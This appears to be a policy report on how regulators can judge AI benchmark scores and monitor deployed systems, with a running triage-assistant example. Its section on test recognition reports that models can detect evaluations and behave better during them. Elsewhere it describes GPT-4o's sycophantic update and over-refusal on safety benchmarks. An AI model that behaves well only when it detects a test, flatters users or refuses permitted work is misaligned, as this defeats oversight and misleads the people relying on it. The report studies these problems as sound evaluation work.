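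Differences of this size could decide whether a product is legal. If a regulator allowed harmful replies to at most 10% of Zhang's requests, GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 would pass under all 12 versions of the judge's instructions, and DeepSeek V3 would fail under all of them. For the other three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the result would depend on the wording of the instructions.

The format of the answers can have a similar effect. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions and found that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 points. Some of that difference may come from the scoring, because software scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI model judged the open ones. In medicine, *Green Shielding* (2026) reports that hiding the answer options cut accuracy by 22.2% on one benchmark, MedQA, and by 3.9% on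 another. An exam-style score may therefore overstate how well a product answers open questions.

A score fails this check if the passing mark lies within the range of scores produced by reasonable changes to the wording, judge or format. The official can only see that range if the provider publishes it. Publishing it isn't difficult. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia reported how much its model's accuracy varied across several prompts, and the standard deviation was below 1 point on all four benchmarks.

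### Construct validity

Where a rule requires "accuracy" or "robustness", the provider has to show that its benchmark measures that property. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found weaknesses in almost all of them. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 17% included any randomly chosen questions, which statistical bounds depend on, and 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

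Just over half of the benchmarks' creators (53%) offered evidence that their test measured what they intended. A test can be valid without published evidence, so some of these figures reflect poor documentation more than poor tests, but an official has to work from the documentation.

Researchers can also check whether tests of the same property agree. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two benchmarks that both measure bias should rank the models in a similar order, but safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked them quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to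 say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may get this wrong because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between tests doesn't prove that a test is badly made, since a word like "bias" can cover several different things. The disagreement is still a problem for a regulator, because if a rule requires low bias, the provider can choose the test on which its model does best.

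Safety benchmarks can give conflicting results even when they draw on similar definitions of harm. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compared five benchmarks that derive their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies, applying all five scoring methods to the same replies. On prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, its own method classed 97% of replies as unsafe, while the JailbreakBench method classed about 12% of them as unsafe. ForbiddenQuestions counts almost any answer as unsafe, whereas JailbreakBench counts only specific harmful details. The benchmarks ranked models similarly for fraud and adult content, but not for privacy, political campaigning or hate.

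A model's refusal rate is a particularly doubtful measure of its safety. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of leading models on biological research prompts, Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model but hardly distinguished requests it should refuse from those it should answer. Grok 4.20 made that distinction better than Claude Opus 4.7 while refusing about half as often.

Most safety benchmarks also ignore how serious a failure is and how often it would come up. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety to pass or fail and only 36 distinguish between levels of harm. The paper suggests multiplying the failure rate in each category by that category's share of real messages. For example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 98% of AIR-Bench's self-harm requests and 85% of its sexual ones,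 and in a large collection of real chats, sexual requests were over 100 times as common as requests about self-harm. The formula therefore gives a failure about once in 90,000 messages for self-harm and once in 110 for sexual content. (Two of the four results printed in the paper, including the one for sexual content, don't follow from its formula.) The calculation still leaves out severity, and one bad reply about self-harm could do more damage than many sexual ones.

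The official should also find out which system produced the score. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00 on an updated version of AIR-Bench, but *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) attributes this entirely to filters that blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The result is good evidence about the filters, but a provider that uses one of these models without its filter can't rely on the score.

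Other software around a model can also change its behaviour. When Gringras used a program that splits each task among several copies of a model, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test and that a single combined safety score shouldn't be the basis for deciding whether to deploy a model.

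### Coverage

AIR-Bench was created to fill gaps in other benchmarks' coverage. In 2024 Zeng and colleagues grouped its detailed risks into 45 medium-level categories and checked which of these three leading safety benchmarks covered. For 21 of the 45 categories, at most one of the three had any prompts. SALAD-Bench, the broadest, covered 32 categories, and HarmBench covered 12. None of the three covered automated decision-making, such as ruling on a loan application, although it appears in EU, US and Chinese rules. The comparison included only three benchmarks, so its results may not hold for the whole field, and AIR-Bench then filled the gaps it found.

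Naphade searched rules and guidance from 2024 to 2026 and added 21 detailed risk categories to AIR-Bench's original 314. The additions include autonomous cyberattacks and the theft of model weights.

The larger gap now is in the kinds of failure testers look for. According to Yu and colleagues, 81% of safety benchmarks test only for known risks with prepared prompts, so they are unlikely to reveal a failure nobody has thought of. About 68% use single exchanges, although some harms develop only over a long conversation. Only 34% come with a statement of which risks they leave out.

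Even a benchmark with hundreds of categories can miss the risk that matters for a particular product. In Naphade's results, many models scored below 0.10 on automated decision-making and on advice in heavily regulated industries, the categories closest to triage. But because AIR-Bench rewards refusal, a well-designed triage assistant would score badly in these categories, and the official would not learn whether its suggestions were right. Coverage is inadequate if the official can think of a serious way the product could fail that none of the questions could reveal.

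### Contamination

A model trained on a benchmark's questions may answer them from memory. Developers can include the questions by accident, because they train models on much of the public internet. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco point out in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 report that several standard benchmarks had ended up in the training data.

SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, was for a time one of the most widely quoted benchmarks. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Exposure to the problems in training raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so a score affected by both is very hard to interpret.

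Developers can also overfit to a benchmark without training on its questions, by keeping whichever methods raise the score. Bean and colleagues regard this as effectively contamination and think it likely even when developers act in good faith. Naphade's results fit this kind of overfitting. When new prompts replaced AIR-Bench's 2024 English prompts, DeepSeek V3.2's score fell from 0.69 to 0.49 and Kimi K2's from 0.81 to 0.62, while GPT-4o's barely changed. However, the new prompts might simply be harder for some models than for others.

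The best way to detect contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and compare a model's scores on the old and new sets. When researchers did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, models did significantly worse on the new questions. Bean and colleagues think this was probably due to contamination, and they recommend that benchmark designers keep some questions private for this kind of check.

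Gasser and colleagues list warning signs that can be checked without writing new test questions, such as a sudden rise to near-perfect scores and leading models bunching together at the top. They also want every major evaluation framework to have an expiry date, after which it would lapse unless someone showed that it still worked. This would suit regulation well, because a law that names a particular benchmark could otherwise require it long after researchers had abandoned it.

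### Recognition of tests

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. Gasser and colleagues use this case as a warning about AI, and add that a model could learn similar behavior without anyone intending it. Since 2025, developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, have reported that leading models can sometimes detect when they are being tested, and that this can affect their behavior.

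As with the toy benchmark built around the word "help", a larger sample won't solve the problem if every case contains the same clue, such as an invented company or an oddly convenient temptation. Reading the model's written reasoning isn't enough either, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it there.

Testers can give the model the same task in an obviously artificial version and a realistic one. If the model behaves better in the artificial version, its score is probably too high. If it behaves the same in both, the result is reassuring only as far as the realistic version was convincing. Records from real use are usually more convincing than invented cases, which is another reason to sample from them.

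The risk of a misleading score is greatest for tests of misconduct, such as deceiving a user, because a model that can behave well may do so only when it detects signs of a test. The risk is probably smaller for tests of skill. A model that can't recognise a heart attack from a nurse's notes won't gain the ability by detecting that the notes are part of a test, though it might answer more carefully.

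### The triage assistant's score sheet

Suppose the provider of the triage assistant reports a score of 92% on a published set of 1,000 emergency cases, in which the assistant gives each patient one of five levels of urgency. The official asks for further tests and receives these results, which are invented:

| Check | Result | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | With five versions of each note, the score stays between 90% and 92%, but 140 patients get a different level in at least one version | The average is stable, but many individual suggestions aren't |
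| Construct validity | Of the 80 errors, 30 put the patient at too low a level | The benchmark counts all errors equally, but these 30 are the most dangerous |
| Coverage | Only 12 of the patients are infants | Too few to show that the assistant is safe for infants |
| Contamination | On 500 new cases written by doctors, the score is 84% | The assistant may have seen the published cases |
| Recognition | On 500 real notes with the names removed, the score is 83% | No sign that the assistant does better on artificial cases |

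*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports a similar rewording result in pathology. Paraphrasing the questions put to four AI systems that interpret tissue slides had no detectable effect on their accuracy but changed 8% to 23% of their answers. An official who saw only the average accuracy would miss these changes. In an emergency department, the same inconsistency could mean that two patients with the same symptoms wait for different lengths of time because their nurses phrased the notes differently.

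Even if the assistant got all 12 infants right, its error rate for infants could still be more than 20%.

The 8-point drop on new cases is more than four standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The new cases might be harder, which the official can check by asking doctors to work through both sets, provided they have seen neither before. If the doctors do equally well on both, the assistant was probably trained on the published cases or tuned to them.

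Until then, the official should disregard the 92% and work from the lower scores. If the assistant judged 84% of patients correctly in use, it would misjudge 32,000 a year, twice as many as the published score implies. The provider should also count how many of the errors on the new cases and real notes put a patient too low, because the figure of 30 in 1,000 comes from the set the assistant may already have seen.

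### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks work well for comparing two versions of the same product, because many of their faults affect both versions alike. The provider can run the old and new versions on the same questions with the same judge and apply McNemar's test. Suppose an update to the triage assistant changes 60 of its 1,000 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. The score falls by only 3 points, but a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. The provider should find the cause before releasing the update. Developers call such a decline a regression, and running a benchmark is inexpensive enough to check for one after every change.

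Comparisons between different companies' models are reliable only when the differences are large. Zhang's judge rated DeepSeek V3 the least safe of the six models under all 12 versions of the instructions, but the order of the models in the middle often changed. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern among 13 models. Gemma 2 was always one of the three safest, and two models altered to stop them refusing were always among the four least safe. One model in the middle moved as many as nine places, depending on the combination of prompts and scoring.

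Regulators can use benchmarks to rule out plainly unsafe systems. A failure is often stronger evidence than a pass because it matters even if the test isn't representative. If an AI assistant tells several patients with obvious signs of a heart attack to wait, a regulator can refuse it without knowing how common such patients are or why the model made the mistake. Someone with medical training should first read the failed cases in case the benchmark's answers are wrong, as they were for many of the SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI audited.

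## Comparing test results with performance in use

Where people already use a system, or an earlier version of it, the official can compare its test results with its record. Published comparisons point to five main reasons the two differ: the test measured the wrong outcome, users behaved differently from testers, the inputs were different, the software had changed, or the failures were too rare to appear in a test. Some tests have predicted the record well, and those cases suggest what a regulator should ask for.

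### The wrong outcome

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model that scores hospital patients on their risk of developing it. Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers at Michigan Medicine tested the model on almost 40,000 hospital stays and, in results published in 2021, reported an AUROC of 0.63.

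Malcom reports the team's explanation in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had counted every case that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing habits vary, and had dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore got credit for identifying patients whom clinicians had already identified. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official one and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic's test had poor construct validity, which more data would not have fixed.

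### Different users

A test of a model alone leaves out the person using it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much this omission matters for medical advice. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed conditions that might explain the symptoms.

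The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having the symptoms, choose one of five responses and name the conditions they had considered. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members used whatever they normally would at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also ran the test with AI models playing the patients.

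| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| AI "patients" using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using the models were no better than the control group at choosing a response, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

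The transcripts show where information was lost. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details, and the user added symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, but many users left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct, so users had to pick out the correct ones and mostly couldn't. Two users described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

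The two usual tests, exam questions and simulated patients, did not predict these problems. The models mostly reached the human pass mark of 60% on 236 exam questions about the same conditions, but in several cases they scored above 80% while the success rate among real users was below 20%. The patients simulated by AI did better than people, and their results in a given scenario poorly predicted how people would do in it.

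The participants weren't ill, and the models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether newer models would do better with real users. Part of the gap in naming conditions may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, and people listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that lists more has an advantage. That objection doesn't apply to the 12-point gap in choosing a response. The triage assistant's users are trained nurses, so their gap could be quite different, but testing the assistant alone wouldn't measure it.

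### Different inputs

The same product can do well in one hospital and badly in another. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that Epic's first sepsis model did worse in centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model scored between 0.47 and 0.83 in outside evaluations, so in at least one setting it ranked patients slightly worse than chance.

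A systematic review is better evidence than a single well-known failure, which could be unrepresentative because researchers and journalists are more likely to write about failures than successes. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of five Epic prediction tools and found lower and more variable performance than Epic had reported. The review covered 22 studies and 2.3 million patients at 34 sites, according to TechTarget. The sepsis model averaged 0.65, and no tool averaged more than 0.79.

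Inputs also vary over time. In OpenAI's data on ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than they changed when a new model replaced it. Changes to the model's instructions may explain some of this variation. Either way, an official who compares one week before an update with one week after it could easily attribute a difference to the wrong cause.

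### Changed software

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

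The update had done well in OpenAI's tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

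OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of real users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' positive response. The trial missed the problem even though it used real conversations, probably because users tend to approve of replies that agree with them. A regulator who asks for evidence from real use therefore also has to specify which outcome to measure.

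OpenAI found the fault within days, but it had hundreds of millions of users to learn from. Hospitals that see 550 emergency patients a day would have far fewer cases.

### Rare failures and missing tests

Some failures become visible only after many people have used a product. Recalls give a rough count of these failures in medical devices. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's recall database for 950 AI devices that the agency had cleared for sale. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls, 109 of them for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. That route doesn't require a prospective test on people.

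Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If 3% of validated devices had a recall, for example, about 8% of the others would. Since so many recalls came early, some of the faults were probably not rare, and a test on patients or their records might have found them.

However, a recall requires someone to notice the fault and act on it. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices and accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too fast, but larger sales could also expose more faults. The study didn't compare any device's test score with its later record, so it can't show how accurately a score predicts performance. It is still evidence that testing before release has some value, because clinically tested devices were less likely to be recalled.

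### Tests that predicted the record

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, and this time the outside results roughly matched the company's own. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.82 to 0.92 for 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had started using the new version. The old version, run in the background on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84.

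Two changes probably explain the agreement. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic trained the new version on Sepsis-3, a standard clinical definition. Wong and colleagues used the same definition. Each of the four health systems also tuned the model on its own past patients first, so the study doesn't show how well the untuned model would have done.

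Even with an accurate AUROC, most of the alerts were false. At the University of Michigan, 4.1% of the patients in the analysis developed sepsis, or 41 in every 1,000. An alarm set to catch 60% of these cases would flag about 25 of the 41, along with 163 (17%) of the 959 patients without sepsis. Only 25 of the 188 alerts, or 13%, would be correct.

The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across the four systems, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The model also couldn't reliably score patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases and are not counted in the accuracy figures.

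OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations with a new model also predicted behaviour in real use fairly well. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their predictions before seeing the results. For six of nine kinds of prohibited content, their forecasts were more accurate than those based on deliberately difficult prompts. They had updated the method after GPT-5.4 came out, so this wasn't quite a forecast made before release. They also showed that an audit of replayed conversations would have revealed the calculator habit before GPT-5.1's release, when that kind of misbehaviour was still new. The data exclude business customers and conversations with attached files, where the method might do worse.

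In both cases, the testers worked with data from real use, and the later check defined failure in the same way. A provider that offers only a published benchmark score usually has neither advantage.

### Monitoring after approval

Post-market monitoring is the systematic collection of data on how a product performs after release. For the triage assistant, the official should agree on a plan with the provider and the hospitals before approval, so that nobody can choose a flattering measure later. Each entry in the log should help to explain a possible gap between the test and the record:

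| What the hospitals log | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The nurse's original note, the patient's age and the hospital | Patients or notes unlike those in the test |
| The assistant's suggestion and the level that staff finally chose | Staff who reject good suggestions or accept bad ones |
| The version of the model, its instructions and any connected software | An update that made the assistant worse |
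| Later diagnosis, return visits and deaths | Harm that the test didn't measure |
| Complaints and near misses | Failures that nobody had thought to list |

The outcome measured in use has to be the same one measured in the test. If doctors set the correct answers for the test by reading the notes, other doctors should judge a random sample of new notes in the same way, without seeing the assistant's suggestions.

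Hospital records alone can be misleading, because using a model changes them. In the sepsis study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, which could make the patient meet the definition and the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues think this may have inflated the model's accuracy, although sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the switch. The triage assistant could cause a similar problem, because patients it rates as urgent will get more tests, and their longer records may make the rating look justified.

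#### Noticing a doubled error rate

Suppose that in the provider's test, the assistant put the patient at too low a level for 20 of the 500 real notes (4%), and that the official accepts this rate because nurses working alone do no better. The monitoring should detect a rise to 8% quickly without raising too many false alarms.

If reviewers expect 13 errors in a sample at the old rate, chance will usually produce between 6 and 20. If the rate has doubled, they should expect 26. An alarm set at 20 errors will go off about 4% of the time if the rate hasn't changed and about 90% of the time if it has doubled. To achieve this, the sample must be large enough to contain about 13 errors at the old rate p, so its size is **n = 13/p**. The rates in the following table are invented.

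| Event | Accepted rate | Patients to review | Time the hospitals take to see that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong level | 16% | 80 | 3 to 4 hours |
| Level too low | 4% | 325 | 14 hours |
| Serious injury after a level that was too low | 1 in 2,000 | 26,000 | 7 weeks |
| Death after a level that was too low | 1 in 20,000 | 260,000 | 16 months |

Doctors would need more than 14 hours to review 325 notes, but they could do it in a month by reading 11 a day. Deaths are too rare to serve as the main warning. If the death rate doubled, it would take 16 months to detect the change, and about 26 patients would die in that time instead of 13.

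Infants again need a separate sample, because 325 random patients would include only about 10 infants. To detect a doubling of the 4% error rate among infants within a month, doctors would have to review 325 of the roughly 500 infants who arrive. The accepted rate is also uncertain, because 20 errors in 500 notes is compatible with a true rate from about 2.5% to 6%. If the alarm goes off in the first month, the assistant may have been worse from the start than the test suggested.

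#### Suspension and reporting

If the hospitals draw a fresh sample every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 39%. One alarm should lead to an investigation and a second sample of 325. If that sample also contains 20 or more errors, the hospitals should stop using the assistant. Two false alarms in a row would occur in only about 2% of years, and the two-step rule would still detect a doubled error rate in the first month more than 80% of the time.

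Some events should lead to suspension without statistical evidence. Examples are an unannounced change of model, a hospital's failure to keep logging, or a repeated, plainly dangerous mistake such as telling patients with obvious signs of a heart attack to wait. The plan also has to specify who can order a suspension. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model, years after outside studies had found that it performed poorly.

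A nurse or doctor who sees a serious error should report it to the hospital's safety office that day. The hospital should then inform the provider and the regulator at the same time, because the provider has a commercial reason to downplay the error. The provider should warn every other hospital that uses the same version. EU and US law impose different reporting duties.

### How much monitoring can replace testing

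Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants regulators to rely mainly on evidence from use. Stoica (2026), in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, argues that nobody can test an AI system in advance on every task, tool and setting it will meet, since some of the tools don't exist yet. Societies govern drivers and doctors with a basic qualification, followed by rules about harm and investigations when something goes wrong. Stoica proposes an "AI Safety Management System" that works in a similar way, based on three principles:

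1. Independent assessors continuously evaluate how systems behave in use, and tests before release serve only as a baseline.
2. Regulators target demonstrable harm. Anything illegal for a person stays illegal when an AI system does it, and regulation goes no further.
3. Obligations grow with a system's impact, autonomy and exposure, and companies that monitor in good faith, disclose incidents and fix them quickly get some legal protection.

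Stoica is co-founder and executive chairman of Arena, which ranks AI models using people's votes, and a rule requiring continuous independent evaluation could bring such companies a lot of work. The argument about unforeseen tools is still good, and the GPT-4o case supports it. The second principle is harder to defend. A person may legally flatter a friend and encourage rash decisions, so a regulator who followed the principle strictly would have had no grounds to act on the GPT-4o update. A faulty triage model can also make the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, whereas a bad doctor works in one place at a time.

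Gasser and colleagues worry that monitoring after release will stop working. They cite a March 2026 NIST report, which found that tests before release get much more money and attention than monitoring, which lacks even settled terminology. NIST listed six things to monitor: whether the system works, how it runs, how people use it, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects. Gasser and colleagues like this list because it doesn't reduce everything to one score. But they argue that any measure, including one used after release, tends to lose its value once companies optimise for it. For instance, a lender's model might pass a fairness audit by using postcodes or shopping habits in place of the characteristics auditors check.

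They propose a public or independent body that would mainly check tests and monitoring methods, with less emphasis on checking AI systems directly. It would regularly review whether each measure still tracks the intended harm, use several evaluators with different incentives, and set an expiry date for each measure. Their best example is the Hubble Space Telescope. Its mirror passed inspection before launch, but the inspection instrument was badly calibrated, and nobody had made an effective independent check. Epic's first sepsis test had much the same problem, which outside researchers discovered using a different definition of sepsis.

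Gasser and colleagues overstate how quickly the measures decay. They write that models adapt to an evaluation while it is under way, but most models don't learn from a test as they take it, and developers usually have to retrain them first. They also leave open who would run and fund the new body, and acknowledge that existing institutions can't yet do this work. A triage regulator could start small by paying a second group of doctors to review some of the same notes and investigating where the two groups disagree.

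The main objection to relying on monitoring is that regulators learn from harm already done. Stanovsky and colleagues expect that regulators who can't guarantee safety in advance will fall back on penalties and lawsuits, and that society would then have to accept the risk of catastrophic failures. They cite thalidomide as an example of learning too late, and blame the harm it did on a lack of adequate scientific tests.

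Thalidomide is an argument for testing, because the United States responded to it by requiring more drug testing. Stanovsky and colleagues accept this argument for drugs but not for deep learning. The December 2025 version of their paper calls for auditing what high-risk systems do in real use, but they object to letting an AI system act alone while regulators wait for the audit results.

The objection is weaker when an error becomes visible early enough for someone to correct it. A pregnant woman who took thalidomide had no sign of the damage for months. If the triage assistant gives a patient too low a priority, a nurse may notice and correct it within minutes, before the patient is harmed. The hospital can still count the error, and counting such errors can reveal a problem long before the number of deaths would.

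Hospitals can also collect a record before the assistant affects anyone, by running it silently on live patients while staff work as usual. Wong and colleagues thought the ideal design was to test both sepsis models silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts and couldn't turn them off. A new product doesn't have that problem. After two months, the official would have about 33,000 real suggestions to sample from. But the record would not show how nurses respond to the suggestions, and in the chatbot trial much of the failure came from the way people and models worked together.

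## Sorting uses into high-risk and lower-risk

Once the official has test results and a monitoring plan, they must decide how much each product may do without human supervision. Under the two-tier proposal, this depends only on what people use the system for, so a sorting mistake could put a dangerous product on sale with just a warning label, or force people to supervise a system that would do better alone.

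### The proposal in full

The proposal requires human oversight for high-risk uses and cigarette-style warnings for all others. Stanovsky and colleagues want regulators to sort products without considering anything about the model except whether its developers used deep learning. For high-risk uses, "no autonomous AI is permitted", so a person must oversee every suggestion, regardless of the model's benchmark scores.

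The January 2025 version gives medical devices and border control as examples of high-risk uses, and games and spam filters as examples of lower-risk ones. The December version lists medical diagnosis, autonomous vehicles and legal decisions as high-risk, and summarisation tools, image generators and content recommendation as lower-risk. These are only illustrations. Stanovsky and colleagues don't claim that any particular use is acceptable or unacceptable, because they regard that as a value judgement for regulators. A statistician can estimate how many patients a triage assistant will misjudge, but deciding how many errors are acceptable requires such a judgement.

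There are several arguments for regulating uses instead of models. Developers keep releasing new models, and a regulator who had to assess each one would struggle to keep up, whereas a use such as emergency triage stays much the same. Deep learning models are also all hard to interpret, so rules based on the internals of one model would be little help with the next. Officials also don't need to understand neural networks to decide that a border guard should review every refusal.

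The workload argument is convincing, but the rule covers only deep learning. A hospital could therefore let a simple computerised checklist rank patients unsupervised, even if it made more mistakes than the AI. Ebers (2024) argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the law should treat technologies with equivalent effects equally. Ebers is a professor of IT law, and a technology industry association supported the work.

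### Questions for the official

The obvious way to start sorting uses is by the worst harm that a plausible error could do to one person. A use is clearly high-risk if that harm is death, serious injury or wrongful imprisonment.

The number of people affected also matters, but it can be misleading on its own. Suppose a million people each read 20 e-mail summaries a day, and one summary in a million hides something important, such as a changed date for an operation. That would affect 20 people a day, or 7,300 a year. The triage assistant, with a 1% error rate, would misjudge only 2,000 patients a year, but some of them could die. Ebers also warns that analysts usually assess risk to society as a whole, so they may dismiss even immense harm to a few people.

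Some errors are easier to undo than others. If a spam filter wrongly removes a message, the user can recover it from the spam folder, but a traveller wrongly turned away at a border may miss a funeral. The European Commission must consider reversibility when it decides whether to add a use to the AI Act's high-risk list. According to Ebers, the other criteria include how autonomously the system operates, whether it has already caused harm, and how much people depend on its output.

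The official should then ask who bears the risk. The comparison with cigarettes works only if the person who reads the warning is the one who may be harmed. An emergency patient doesn't choose the triage assistant, and a label on the nurse's screen gives the patient no say in its use.

The last question is whether a person could intervene in time. A nurse who disagrees with the assistant usually has a few minutes to act. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second, so it travels about 28 metres before a remote supervisor with a two-second reaction time responds. Where there is no time to intervene, compulsory oversight is a formality, and regulators have to choose between forbidding the use and demanding much better evidence before allowing it.

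### Three products

The table below applies these questions to the two products in the invented case and to a companion chatbot, which is designed to act as a friend or romantic partner.

| Question | Triage assistant | E-mail summaries | Companion chatbot for teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible harm to one person | Death after delayed treatment | A missed deadline or appointment | Suicide |
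| Can anyone undo the error? | Often, if staff notice quickly | Usually, because the original message is still there | Not in the worst case |
| People exposed | 200,000 patients a year | Everyone who installs it | Possibly millions of teenagers |
| Who bears the risk? | Patients, who didn't choose it | Mainly the user | The user, who is a minor |
| Could a person intervene in time? | Yes, the nurse | Yes, the reader | Rarely, because the conversation is private |
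| Tier | High | Lower | High |

The first two are easy to sort, although the e-mail product would be high-risk if a hospital used it to summarise referrals from family doctors.

Companion chatbots are harder to classify, because their providers can reasonably describe them as entertainment, and games are a standard example of a lower-risk use. In 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbots heavily, died by suicide. In 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California brought a similar case against OpenAI over ChatGPT. A regulator can't treat the risk as trivial, even though a lawsuit doesn't prove that a chatbot caused a death. In the experiment by Stanovsky and colleagues, Llama 3 8B refused a question about suicide methods in one format and answered it in another.

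Their proposal handles this case badly. The January version includes mock-ups of warning labels for a web chatbot and a children's toy, which suggests that both could go in the lower tier. But relying on labels assumes that users can weigh the risk for themselves, which is a poor assumption for a children's toy, since society generally doesn't let children make that judgment about cigarettes.

The proposal also defines risk in terms of malfunction. Stanovsky and colleagues contrast this with the AI Act, which they say deals mainly with misuse, bias and other problems that remain when a model works as designed. A companion chatbot that encourages a lonely teenager to withdraw from friends may be working as designed, so an official who asked only about malfunctions could miss the main danger.

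Putting the chatbot in the high-risk tier creates a different problem, because nobody can review every message in millions of private conversations. The practical options are to exclude minors or to bring in a trained person when a conversation turns to self-harm. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025.

### Robotaxis

Autonomous vehicles are on the December list of high-risk uses, so the proposal would put a human operator back in charge of every robotaxi. Waymo has offered driverless rides to the public since 2020, and its safety record is strong evidence against such a rule.

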